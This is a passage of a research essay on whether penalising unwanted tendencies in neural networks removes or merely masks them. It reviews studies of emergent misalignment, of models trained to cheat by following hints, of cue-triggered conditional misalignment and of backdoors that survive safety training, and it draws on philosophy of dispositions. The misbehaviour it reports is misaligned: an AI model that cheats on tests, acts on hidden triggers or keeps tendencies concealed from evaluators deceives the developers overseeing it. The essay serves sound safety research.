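Steering takes its signal from the original network, which could still recognise birds, and amplifies it. With α at 1, each feature would return to its original value. With α at 10, a feature that had fallen from 1 to 0.2 ends up at 8.2. High accuracy therefore shows that the later layers can still turn a very strong bird signal into the answer "bird", but it does not show that the treated network still produces such a signal itself.

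The Retrain row suggests that much of the accuracy under steering comes from the signal itself. Jang and colleagues made this model by fine-tuning the pretrained network on only the other nine classes, so it had never learned to call anything a bird in this task. Steering still raised its accuracy on birds from 0% to between 95.7% and 99.6%, depending on the layer. They attribute this to features inherited from pretraining, which is plausible. But the test then can't distinguish a network that kept what it learned about birds in fine-tuning from one that was never fine-tuned on them. For petrol pumps at layer 8, only L1-Sparse scored higher than Retrain.

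The test can also be wrong in the other direction. If a treatment changes only the layers after layer 8, the difference in the formula is 0 and steering adds nothing. The treatment then looks like deletion, even though every feature at layer 8 is unchanged. This may be why EU-K and CF-K scored so low, since they usually change only the last few layers.

Better controls could show whether the network retained the answer or the intervention supplied it. Experimenters could set α to 1, or steer a control network whose pretraining also contained no birds. They could also add the bird features while the network processes a picture of a truck. If it answers "bird", the added features are enough to produce that answer regardless of the picture. The most convincing option is a correction that can't contain the answer, such as the one Xiang and colleagues derived from questions about other authors.

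After deleting the 12 parts of speech from BERT, Elazar and colleagues checked that the deletion had been selective by giving the network the correct part of speech as an extra input and fine-tuning its output stage. Accuracy rose to 97.3%, higher than before the deletion. Matching or exceeding the old accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the network had kept any of the deleted information.

### Erased pictures

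Recovering something that was supposedly removed is better evidence that some of it remained in the network when the clue used to recover it gives away less. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, compared several kinds of clue in a diffusion model, an image generator that turns random noise into a picture in small steps (50 in this case), with the prompt guiding each step.

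Lu and colleagues propose two ways that erasing a concept from an image model might work. In guidance-based avoidance, the prompt no longer steers the model towards the concept, but the model could still generate it. In destruction-based removal, the prompt still steers the model towards the concept, but the model has become unlikely to generate images of it and produces something similar instead.

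They tested seven methods on ten kinds of object and three art styles, using four kinds of probe:

- They searched for inputs that bring the concept back, for example by optimising an artificial word until the model draws it.
- They gave the model visual context, which was either a picture with a part missing or an unfinished picture that the original model had worked on for 5 or 10 steps.
- They added extra noise after each step, so that the model explored a wider range of pictures.
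- They tracked what the model drew in place of the concept as the erasure became stronger.

The table shows how often a classifier recognised the concept, except in the last column, which shows how often it recognised unrelated concepts the model was supposed to keep.

| Method | Ordinary prompt | Optimised word | Unfinished picture (10 steps) | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
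| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

UCE, ESD-x and ESD-u look like avoidance, and gradient ascent looks most like destruction. As the erasure became stronger, gradient ascent and Task Vector settled on a consistent substitute for the concept, while the two ESD methods produced more varied pictures. The evidence for Task Vector, RECE and STEREO is mixed. Task Vector resisted optimised inputs but could still fill in missing parts of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. RECE resisted one kind of adversarial prompt fairly well, at 7.2%, but not the optimised word. STEREO resisted most probes but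 often completed the original model's unfinished pictures.

The noise contains no information about the concept, so recovering the concept from it is the best evidence that the model had kept something. However, Lu and colleagues kept the best match from several attempts, which favours lucky results. An unfinished picture contains much more information, since the original model has already done a fifth of the work. A model never trained on churches might be able to finish one from there, and the study has no such control. The missing-part test is hard to interpret because the classifier was given the whole picture, including the part that was never missing, and its accuracy stayed between about 62% and 69% for every method.

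Gradient ascent left the model much worse at drawing unrelated things, so its resistance to recovery may also be partly due to general damage. In some cases, even after gradient ascent or STEREO, extra noise brought back a church that the optimised inputs had failed to recover.

All this concerns the ability to draw something. For a motivation, the ranking of the two mechanisms might be reversed. A developer who wants to remove a motivation wants to change what the model steers towards. A model that still steers towards something it can no longer make has lost the capability but not the motivation.

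### Can any network be read as implementing any algorithm?

These experiments rely on the assumption that researchers can tell which part of a network's activity stands for a bird or a piece of cheese. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows how much depends on that assumption.

Causal abstraction is a method for testing whether a network implements a particular algorithm. A researcher proposes an algorithm with an intermediate variable, such as whether the cheese is on the left, and looks for a map from the network's activations to that variable. To test the map, the researcher runs the network on one input, replaces the part of the activity assigned to the variable with its value from another input, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. If it always does, the network counts as implementing the algorithm.

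Sutter and colleagues prove, under fairly mild assumptions, that if the map can be any reversible function, a perfect map exists for any algorithm and any network that solve the same task. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that every layer has some pattern of activity leading to each possible output.

Roughly, this works because the activations identify the input, so the map can calculate the algorithm's variable from them and store it in a separate coordinate. After the swap, the reverse map can produce activations that give whatever output the algorithm requires, so the map itself is carrying out the algorithm.

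This is a serious problem for the distinction between removal and suppression. Suppose one algorithm ignores cheese by balancing a pull towards it with an equal push away, and another ignores it by having neither. Both produce the same routes, so under the theorem's assumptions any network that ignores cheese implements both. Its motivation would be suppressed under one map and removed under another. Ramsey, Stich and Garon worried that no part of a network might correspond to a given belief, but here the problem is that too many parts could.

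The experiments suggest that this also happens in practice. In one task, a language model reads about two people, one of whom gives something to the other, and has to name the recipient. The two smallest models tested never learned to do this, but flexible maps still matched them to an algorithm that solves the task. The match was perfect even for models with random weights.

### Restricting the map

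The obvious reply is to allow only linear maps. In the largest model that Sutter and colleagues followed through training, linear maps fitted the algorithm well only after the model had learned the task, as they should in a useful test. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) also reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that represents such a variable nonlinearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also limits how much its linear maps can amplify their inputs.

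But linear maps can mislead too. Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that the maps had learned part of the task. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear maps combine causally unrelated features to imitate the variable the researcher is seeking. In one of its examples, the gender of a sentence's subject appears to control whether the verb is singular or plural. More flexible maps make such errors more likely, but stricter ones can miss real features.

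Another reply is to require that the map work on unfamiliar cases. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, it failed. This is evidence that the perfect matches were overfitting, though the map did work on new sentences with familiar names. For flattery, the unfamiliar cases could be topics not used to fit the map.

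A third restriction concerns location. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions doesn't establish where in the network a variable is represented. A stricter standard, constructive abstraction, requires each variable to have a separate block of the network's variables. If the blocks must consist of whole neurons, many networks that mix their features will fail the test, whatever motivations they have.

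Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much added flexibility a given gain in accuracy justifies. Comparing networks partly avoids the problem, because researchers can apply the same restrictions to both. If a simple linear map finds a pull towards cheese in the treated network but not in a never-trained control, the map's flexibility alone can't explain the difference. A developer without that control can still run the method on a network with random weights, which takes almost no computation to make. If the method finds the motivation there as well, finding it in the treated network is no evidence that the motivation survived.

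## Do findings about erased knowledge carry over to motivations?

Nearly all the experiments on whether erased knowledge survives inside a network concern Korean, multiplication, medical facts or pictures of birds, but a developer who has penalised flattery or cheating wants to know whether a tendency survives. A capable model usually has much less to learn to acquire a tendency than to acquire a body of knowledge, so fast relearning is weaker evidence that a tendency survived.

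### What fast relearning is evidence of

A model can't work out an arbitrary fact from what it already knows. Suppose a developer invents 1,000 authors and gives each a birthplace from a list of 100 cities. Each birthplace takes about 6.6 bits to specify, so a model that has never seen the answers lacks about 6,600 bits, and only training on the answers can supply them. If a treated model gives most of the birthplaces after retraining on a few of them, its weights must have still contained the others.

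Learning a tendency can take far less information than learning a body of knowledge. A model trained on a large share of the internet can already write characters who flatter, lie and cheat. Training only has to select one of them, and choosing one character out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits. (Gradient descent doesn't learn a fixed number of bits per example, so the figures only show the difference in scale.) If a treated model flatters again after 50 examples, it may have kept its old tendency, or it may have learned a new one as quickly as any capable model would.

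Savings are also harder to measure when the control learns quickly. If the control needs 2,000 steps to learn a language and the treated model needs 200, the difference is unlikely to be chance. But if the control needs 20 steps to start flattering and the treated model needs 15, the difference could easily be noise.

Work on knowledge doesn't have this problem to the same degree. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) measured savings for individual facts that models had only partly forgotten. Starting ahead of the control could make these models seem to learn faster, but the savings stayed positive after a statistical adjustment for the head start. *Lost but not erased* (2026) found a relearning advantage in speech models that had switched from one language to another, and swapped layers between models to locate it. In both studies, a control has to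 learn most of the material from the beginning.

### A character that was already there

The best-known example of a tendency that takes little training to produce is emergent misalignment. In a paper published in *Nature* in 2026, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant supplied insecure code without saying it was insecure. The models then praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts in conversations unrelated to code, although the training data contained no examples of this. The result is closer to a motivation than most of what researchers have tested, because it shifts the model's behaviour in a similar direction across many situations. However, a generally bad character isn't the same as a drive towards one particular outcome.

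*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes that so little training has such a broad effect because pretraining had already taught the model many characters, and narrow bad examples amplify the ones most likely to produce such examples. The paper used a sparse autoencoder to find directions in GPT-4o's internal activity that grew stronger after training on bad examples. The most influential one responds, in ordinary text, to the speech of morally questionable characters, and strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reaches a similar view and cites a finding by Soligo and colleagues that separately trained misaligned models end up with nearly the same direction.

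Reversing the change took even less training. After 35 steps of four examples each, a misaligned GPT-4o retrained on secure code gave misaligned answers 0.1% of the time, and one retrained on correct health advice 0.5% of the time. The model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code, however. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* therefore suggests that training in the original domain may reverse more of the fine-tuning, while training in another domain mainly suppresses its spread. On a wider set of questions, some kinds of misbehaviour were still above their original level after 180 steps.

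*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) casts some doubt on how fast the reversal is. It at first found that a few good examples undid the misalignment almost at once, but then traced most of this effect to the lengths of the responses in the training data. With the lengths equalised, further training could still switch the models back and forth between misaligned and aligned behaviour. We would expect this repeated switching if training selects among characters the model already has, without building or destroying any.

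If that is right, the bad character was in the model before it saw any insecure code, and a control model never trained on that code has it too. Removing what the insecure code added would leave the character in place and take away only the model's inclination to act it out. A developer who searched for the character afterward would still find it and might wrongly conclude that the removal had failed.

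How strongly the model activates the toxic character is more informative. When 5% of the training examples were bad, the toxic-character direction was already clearly more active, although the misalignment score was 0%. Misaligned answers first appeared when the share of bad examples reached a level somewhere between 25% and 75%. Comparing this activity in a treated model and in one never trained on the bad examples could therefore reveal a remaining inclination that the standard questions miss.

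Penalising the direction itself has worked poorly. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes two earlier attempts to keep a model from learning a tendency by penalising internal activity during training. In one, the model had learned to bypass the penalty by the second pass through the data. In the other, the model came to represent the trait along different directions. Completely blocking the relevant directions worked better, and the tendency didn't re-emerge in a second pass.

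### A habit that the untouched model already had

In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) planted two tendencies in language models, suppressed them, and then tried to bring them back. Their main model was GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with about 20 billion weights.

The first tendency was a narrow habit of cheating on multiple-choice questions. Some questions came with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a professor's supposed opinion or a line of grading code. The researchers trained the model on 2,000 questions, 80% of them with hints, paired with reasoning in which the test-taker notices the hint, decides to follow it and then carries on as if solving the problem. They then took the questions that the model answered correctly without a hint and counted how often adding one changed its answer to the wrong one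 the hint pointed to. The rate was 26.1% in the original model and 70.3% after the training.

To suppress the habit, they used 1,000 new questions with hints. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model on examples of honest reasoning and the right answer. Reinforcement learning gave a reward of +1 for the right answer and −1 for the planted one. Their own method, PEARL, is a form of reinforcement learning designed for the stage when the model cheats too rarely for ordinary penalties to have much effect. It saves cheating answers the model gave before suppression, cuts them off at random points, and makes the model continue from there. The reward depends only on the continuation, so the model keeps practicing how to recover from bad starts it would no longer make by itself.

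The researchers then trained the suppressed models either on the original cheating examples or on 6,000 ordinary solutions to maths and coding problems.

| Rate of following hints | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | PEARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| After suppression | 5.9% | 6.6% | 2.0% |
| After 500 cheating examples | 7.5% | 9.4% | 5.8% |
| After 2,000 cheating examples | 35.5% | 36.3% | 21.8% |
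| After 6,000 ordinary solutions | 11.1% | 12.4% | 4.1% |

The untouched model followed 26.1% of the hints, so a treatment that undid exactly what the planted training had done would bring the rate back to 26.1%, not to zero. All three treatments brought it far below that, so they must have changed something else as well. They may have weakened the model's original tendency to follow hints, or taught it to resist hints in general. A model without the planted habit could still follow a quarter of the hints, while a model that still has it could follow almost none because a stronger habit of ignoring hints holds it back. Whether a tendency has been removed is therefore a separate question from whether the behaviour ever happens, and a developer may care more about the behaviour.

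After 2,000 cheating examples, the PEARL model was still below the untouched model's rate, while the other two were about ten points above it. Judging how quickly the cheating returned requires knowing how fast an untouched model learns to cheat under the same conditions, but no untouched model went through the later training. The first training can't provide that comparison because it used batches of 32 and three passes through the data, for about 190 updates. The later training used batches of 128, so 2,000 examples made up only about 16 updates. An untouched model might have reached 35.5% in even fewer updates, although 16 looks fast.

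In a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, gradient ascent on the cheating examples cut the rate of following hints to 0.6%, the lowest of any method. But the model stopped following hints because it could hardly answer hinted questions at all. It answered only 0.7% of them correctly, compared with 39.5% of the same questions without hints.

The rise after training on ordinary maths and coding solutions looks like the recovery that Harvey and Stone found after unrelated training. But the untouched model followed a quarter of the hints, so the training may instead have restored the model's original trust in hints and left the planted habit suppressed or absent. Giving an untouched model the same training would help distinguish these explanations, but the experiment did not include this comparison. In Qwen3-4B, the rate rose much less after supervised fine-tuning, from 3.9% to 4.5%, but after PEARL it rose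 about as much as in the larger model, from 1.6% to 4.0%.

### Relearning more slowly than a beginner

The second tendency was emergent misalignment, which He and colleagues planted with 6,000 examples of insecure code. Afterwards, GPT-OSS-20B gave misaligned answers to eight open-ended questions 29.5% of the time. This tendency has no single cue to target, so they treated it with 500 general safety prompts with good answers, and also tried secure code for comparison. They then trained the suppressed models on insecure code again.

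| Misaligned answers | Before retraining | After 2,000 examples | After 6,000 | After 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.45% | 13.31% | 19.11% | 26.52% |
| Secure code | 4.58% | 11.29% | 14.87% | 16.84% |
| Supervised safety training | 3.83% | 7.21% | 10.48% | 14.82% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.15% | 4.30% | 5.52% | 6.28% |
| PEARL | 1.02% | 1.15% | 1.42% | 1.67% |

(The last two rows had a short round of supervised training first.)

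The base model appears to be the untouched GPT-OSS-20B, since its scores before retraining match that model's. It therefore serves as a never-trained control, and it became misaligned faster than the treated models in the table. The model with supervised safety training needed about 15,000 examples to reach the level of misalignment that the base model reached after 2,000. The savings formula gives a strongly negative result here, as it did for medical knowledge in Glarou and Jaggi's experiments.

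The obvious candidate for the obstacle here is safety training, which the treated models had been through and the base model hadn't. A fairer control would be a base model trained on the same 500 safety examples but never on insecure code. If the treated model became misaligned faster than that control, some of the old tendency had probably survived. Without that comparison, PEARL's excellent result is equally consistent with complete removal and with an intact tendency that is very strongly opposed.

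The study gives decent evidence about why PEARL's effect lasts. Supervised training on the same interrupted answers, each followed by a written recovery, let misalignment climb to 12.54% after 18,000 examples, so training on bad openings isn't enough. Ordinary reinforcement learning with as many attempts per prompt as PEARL also ended with a higher misalignment rate, 1.50% compared with PEARL's 0.12%. The same judge model both supplied the rewards and graded the answers, which could have biased the results, but PEARL also did better when other models did the grading.

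Training on ordinary maths and coding solutions did not bring this tendency back. The rate in the supervised model fell from 3.62% to 0.88%, and the other models' rates changed by at most 0.13 percentage points. General training may pull a model towards the habits of the untouched model, which follows many hints but hardly ever gives misaligned answers. This would explain why only the hint-following returned, without assuming that one planted tendency survived and the other didn't, but two tendencies are too few to establish it.

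### The same rate but a different speed

Evidence that tendencies do leave something behind comes from Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*. They derived a formula for how fast fine-tuning changes the chance that a model behaves well, and it works the same way for bad behaviour. Let b be the model's probabilities for the next token in cases where its answer will turn out bad, g the same for cases where its answer will turn out good, and p the probabilities in the training text. In the simplest version, the training text pulls the model towards bad behaviour with a strength of

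$$F = (b - g)\cdot p$$

Suppose two models each misbehave 1% of the time, and a bad training example begins with a token that good answers never use. When the first model misbehaves, it starts with any of ten tokens with equal probability, so b is 0.1 for that token and F is 0.1. The second model was previously trained on such examples and starts with that token 90% of the time when it misbehaves, so F is 0.9 and the pull is nine times as strong. Yet the token's overall probability is 0.1% in the first model and 0.9% in the second, a difference that ordinary testing would probably miss.

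Huang and colleagues call the resulting speed-up rehearsal priming. In experiments on safety, emergent misalignment and the positive or negative tone of text, models relearned a behaviour faster than they had first learned it. This is better evidence of a leftover than fast relearning alone, because it compares the second round of learning with the first. But in this example the leftover is a memory of what misbehaviour would sound like. The second model is no more inclined to misbehave than the first, so by the definition used here, it need not have kept more of the motivation.

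The formula has a second part, the rebound force, which pushes a model away from its present behaviour. In the simplest version, this force is stronger when the model's good answers are all alike. The relevant term, the sum of the squared probabilities, is 0.1 for ten equally likely openings to a good answer and 1 for a single stock refusal. Suppression that teaches one standard refusal should therefore be easier to undo than suppression that teaches varied good answers. Experiments that varied the diversity of the safety data were consistent with this. The derivation assumes that the way training on one example affects others stays fairly stable during fine-tuning, which is more plausible for short runs than for long ones.

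### Contexts where the tendency returns

Besides measuring speed of return, researchers have adapted the animal test of returning a rat to its old chamber. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. Its rate of misaligned answers to the standard questions fell almost to zero. The equivalent of the old chamber was an instruction to format the answer like a piece of code. With that instruction, the rate was 0.41%, compared with 0% in an untouched model. That was about ten answers in 2,400, mostly to two of the eight questions, so the remaining tendency was real but very weak.

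The effect was much larger when the good and bad examples were mixed. A model trained on 90% insecure code and 10% harmless conversation gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions, but 25.0% of the time with the code format. In another experiment, 20% of the training data were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The resulting model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip, but never to someone bored on a road trip.

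Mixed training keeps presenting the bad examples. Walther and colleagues found renewal in navigating agents whose intact memory did much the same. When the harmless examples come after the bad ones instead, nothing in the training maintains the old behaviour. Training may create the mixed condition by accident if it penalises a behaviour in some situations but still rewards it in others.

A cue can bring back a trained behavior even when its meaning differs from that of the training context. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 to give answers that fit Hitler's biography when instructed to adopt an unexpected character in role-play. Without that instruction, most of the models almost never claimed to be Hitler. But when instructed *never* to adopt unexpected characters, some of them made the claim at a substantial rate. A developer who tests only the contexts that seem relevant could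 easily miss one that brings the behavior back.

These training sets are artificial, but Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues reported something similar in November 2025 using Anthropic's own training environments. A model that had learned to cheat for reward still showed misalignment in some contexts after safety training. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues had planted conditional behaviours in language models and found that the behaviours could survive standard safety training.

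### When the masked tendency is a good one

Fine-tuning can also weaken tendencies that developers want to keep. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that other developers had trained to reason at length. Such models answer harmful requests more often than comparable ordinary chat models. Li, Si and colleagues argue that the tendency to refuse is still there but that reasoning masks it.

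Their first evidence is that three kinds of safety prompt lowered the rate of harmful answers in one model with seven billion weights from 45% to between 23% and 34%. Accuracy on school maths problems also fell, from 92% to between 81% and 87%. The drop in harmful answers shows that the model has the capability to refuse when something induces it to, but not that a suppressed inclination to refuse survives, because a model without one could also follow an instruction to be careful.

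The second experiment is more direct. The researchers looked for neurons that mattered for reasoning but not for safe answers, and deleted them. Harmful answers became much rarer, whereas deleting a random 20% of the neurons made little difference. This is what we would expect if the reasoning machinery was overriding a tendency to refuse. But a model that reasons less well may also be less able to write a detailed harmful answer. The researchers also chose the pruning settings by how safe the pruned model was on one of their two safety tests, which favours a good result on that test.

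They then trained the full model so that its internal activity on harmful requests resembled that of the pruned model. After 300 steps, harmful answers on the same test fell from 45% to 1%, and accuracy on the maths problems fell by only one point. Restoring refusals with so little training doesn't show that a tendency to refuse had survived, because a capable model might learn to refuse just as quickly without ever having been inclined to. For the same reason, the quick return of a bad tendency isn't enough to show that it had survived. Li, Si and colleagues note that the developers of several of these models didn't start from safety-trained ones. Any hidden tendency to refuse in those models can't be left over from safety training, though it might come from pretraining text in which people decline such requests.

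Developers benefit if they can change tendencies with little training, provided that the change lasts. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents searched for training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, agreeing with users to flatter them, and power seeking. Each method trained a model for about 30 minutes on one processor. The best methods also worked on a test that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a separate trial, training on about 2,400 examples raised the alignment score of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model.

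The improvements carried over to new questions and larger models, but Chen and colleagues did not test whether they persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Companies routinely use such training to improve models' reasoning, and the results from Li, Si and colleagues suggest that training for reasoning can unintentionally weaken a good tendency.

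## Is "removed or only suppressed" the right question to ask?

A glass wrapped in packing material won't break when dropped, but people still call it fragile. Philosophers call properties like fragility dispositions because they concern what a thing would do in certain conditions, whether or not those conditions ever arise. A motivation is also a disposition, since it pushes the policy towards some outcome whenever a suitable situation comes up. Since the 1990s, philosophers have argued about whether an object still has a disposition if something always prevents it from showing, and their arguments apply to penalised networks too.

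### Finks and masks

In *Finkish Dispositions*, David Lewis (1997) rejected the simplest definition of a disposition, which says that a thing is disposed to respond to a stimulus in some way if and only if it would respond that way whenever the stimulus came. He called this definition "simple indeed – but false" and credited the refutation to C. B. Martin, who had published it in 1994. If the definition were true, a network that ignores the cheese in every maze would have no disposition to approach it, and tests of behaviour could settle whether a penalty had removed the motivation.

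Martin's examples involve finks, which take a disposition away just when it would otherwise show. *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks* (Handfield and Bird, 2008) describes a fire that would burn a house down if it got too hot. When the fire gets that hot, a heat detector sets off a sprinkler that puts it out. The fire is disposed to destroy the house, although it never would.

Suppose the detector drops steel plates around the fireplace instead. The fire burns just as fiercely but can't spread. The plates are a mask (Bird calls it an antidote), which leaves the disposition in place but blocks its effect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), Mark Johnston in 1992 and Bird in 1998 used the standard example, packing material, against the simple definition.

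A network could contain either kind of mechanism. If an early layer detects cheese and blanks the channels that would otherwise produce the pull toward it, that layer works like the sprinkler. If the pull arises as usual and a later layer cancels it, the later layer works like the plates.

Lewis proposed a better definition. Roughly, a glass is fragile if it has some intrinsic property, such as its molecular structure, that would combine with a blow to break it if the glass kept the property for long enough. He called this property the causal basis of the fragility. The definition works for finks because it includes the condition that the glass keeps the basis. Masks are harder, since a wrapped glass keeps its molecular structure and still doesn't break.

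The opposite mistake is also possible. An iron pot isn't fragile, but as Handfield and Bird point out, a pot with a grenade attached will break when someone hits it, if the detonator is sensitive enough. Philosophers call this a mimic. Some tests for suppressed knowledge work like the grenade. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods for making language models forget, describes attacks that optimise extra numbers in a model's input until it gives a supposedly forgotten answer. Other researchers found that such attacks can draw out answers the model never knew, so the answer can come from the attack.

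Masks outside a network are easy to classify. Suppose a developer leaves a model's weights alone and adds a separate program that blocks flattering replies. Lewis held that two things with exactly the same intrinsic properties, under the same laws of nature, have the same dispositions. He imagined a sorcerer who guards a glass and will cast a spell to stop it breaking if anything hits it. The glass is still fragile, because it is identical to other fragile glasses from the same production line. By the same reasoning, the model is as disposed to flatter with the filter as it was without it. A training penalty, however, changes the weights, so the penalised network is no longer identical to the original and the argument doesn't apply.

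### When the mask is part of the object

Handfield and Bird argue that an object can't contain a fink or mask for one of its own dispositions. If the sorcerer enchants the glass itself so that its structure changes whenever something hits it, they think the glass is no longer fragile.

Their example of an internal mask is about digesting milk. Joon can't digest lactose, so he adds lactase, the enzyme that breaks it down, to his milky drinks. He is still lactose intolerant, but the added lactase masks it. Jim's body makes its own lactase. Nobody would say that Jim is also lactose intolerant and that his lactase masks it.

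They add that it matters which object we mean. A large enough pile of uranium is disposed to melt down. If it is combined with control rods and a fail-safe that drops the rods when radiation rises, the whole assembly is not disposed to melt down, though the uranium still is. On this view, if a penalty creates something inside a network that reliably cancels the pull towards cheese, the network as a whole has lost the pull, though one part of it still has it.

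In *Unfinkable dispositions*, Handfield adapts an idea of Sungho Choi's to distinguish dispositions from other properties. Choi imagined a triangle that would turn into a rectangle as soon as anyone began to count its corners. Until then it is a triangle, so an object can have both a shape and an internal fink for it. Choi and Handfield deny that an object can have both a disposition and an internal fink for it. Applied to the toy maze network, their view implies that the cheese weight of 0.8 is still there, like the triangle's shape, but the network's disposition to approach cheese beside the outer wall is gone.

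Tugby (2016) defends the other side in *On the Reality of Intrinsically Finkable Dispositions*, using the example of a robot called Batfink. Its body carries enough charge to kill anyone who touches it, but a built-in modulator disconnects the battery at the first touch. If Batfink isn't disposed to electrocute people, it is unclear why it needs the modulator, a worry Lauren Ashwell raised about such cases in 2010. A critic can answer that Batfink would gain the disposition if someone removed the modulator. Tugby replies that removing it adds nothing to the robot, and a mere absence can't give a thing a new power, so Batfink must have had the disposition already.

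He derives a test from this. An object has an internally blocked disposition if it has a part that we would ordinarily think confers the disposition, and if someone could remove the blocker without adding anything.

The toy maze network passes Tugby's test. Penalties near the outer wall left it with a cheese weight of 0.8 and a wall weight of −0.4. Beside the wall, the wall activation is 2, so the two weights contribute 0.8 and −0.8 to the logit and cancel out. The cheese weight produces the pull, and setting the wall weight to 0 removes the blocker. If the penalties had all come in the open part of the maze, the cheese weight would be 0 and there would be no pull to unblock. The test therefore separates two cases that look the same in training. Jain and colleagues' letter-counting network arguably passes too, because deleting a few neurons brought back much of its old skill.

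Choi objected to internal masks in general. Aluminium has the kind of microstructure that makes other metals rust, but it forms a protective skin of oxide. He argued that anyone who accepts internal masks must say that aluminium is disposed to rust, which he considers absurd. Tugby agrees that aluminium is not disposed to rust, but says it fails his test, because the only way to stop the skin from forming is to turn the metal into a different substance.

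Many penalised networks may have no detachable part that does the suppressing. Yang, Sondej and colleagues found none in the models they studied, where preference training against toxicity shifted neurons throughout the network. It is also unclear what counts as adding something to a network. Raising a bias from −0.5 to 0 deletes a number and raising it from 0 to 0.5 inserts one, but both changes move the output by the same amount.

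Kittle (2015), in *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks*, suggests that the dispute is partly about incomplete descriptions. A metallurgist tests metal rods at 10 to 20 kelvin and finds that some break when she drops them, though none would break in her kitchen. She can correctly say in the laboratory that a rod is disposed to break and at home that it isn't, because a disposition is fully defined only when its circumstances are specified. The toy network is likewise disposed to approach cheese in the open, where the logit is 0.8, but not beside the wall, where the logit is 0.

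Kittle adds that a disposition needn't produce its response every time. A football player might count as disposed to carry the ball all the way if he does so in 30% of attempts, and as disposed to drop it if he does so in 20%. He can have both dispositions at once, and sometimes one will mask the other. Choi can't accept this, because his analysis requires the response to follow every time. Language models sample their words from a probability distribution, so opposing tendencies in them probably resemble the football player's.

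### A man who doesn't smoke

A man who gave up smoking ten years ago might still crave a cigarette after dinner but never light one. Someone who agrees with Handfield and Bird would have to say that he isn't disposed to smoke, because what stops him is part of him. This sounds odd, but they can reply that the craving is a separate disposition, and that nothing masks it, because he feels it after every dinner.

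A philosopher who accepts internal masks would say that the man is disposed to smoke and that his self-control masks that disposition. This explains why he leaves the table when his friends light up. Tugby makes a similar point about a flying bird, which has to work constantly to stay in the air and so is in some sense disposed to fall.

Both sides agree that the man differs from someone who has never wanted a cigarette. The case seems easy because his urge has other effects, such as discomfort and distraction. A cancelled pull in a network may have no other effects. It takes no extra effort either, since an ordinary network does the same amount of arithmetic whether its internal signals agree or conflict. The nearest thing to strain may be the pattern Yang, Kim and colleagues looked for, in which some neurons support an answer while others oppose it, but researchers have to look inside the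 network to find it.

The two sides would also agree about what happens if someone sets the wall weight to 0, but they disagree about whether to say that the whole network had the disposition beforehand. For a developer, the useful question in this debate is which object to assess. People who can only send prompts interact with the whole network, which corresponds to the uranium, rods and fail-safe together. Anyone who can download the weights can also remove the part that suppresses the disposition, as someone with access to the reactor could take out the rods.

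### Two goals with one name

Research on machine unlearning, which tries to make trained models forget, contains a similar confusion. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) separates two goals that are both called unlearning. One is to remove information from a model, such as a particular person's data. The other is to keep certain things out of its outputs, such as pictures that resemble Spiderman.

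Ren and colleagues sort existing methods by their aim, counting gradient ascent as an attempt at removal and training a model to answer "I don't know" as suppression. But they argue that gradient ascent mostly suppresses as well. Their best evidence comes from facts about invented authors. Before treatment, a model's internal activity was similar for questions about authors it was going to forget, authors it would keep, and authors it had never seen. After treatment, its activity for questions about the forgotten authors was very different from its activity for the other two groups. If the model had lost the facts, its activity should have been similar for forgotten authors and authors it had never seen. The model also did worse on an ordinary question when that question appeared next to one about a forgotten author. The researchers conclude that the model has learned to treat the forgotten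 material as a signal to act ignorant.

They think suppression is often enough in practice, as long as the model behaves under the conditions developers expect, but that data protection law may require removal. A motivation is a harder case because developers worry about how it will affect the model's behavior in conditions they don't expect.

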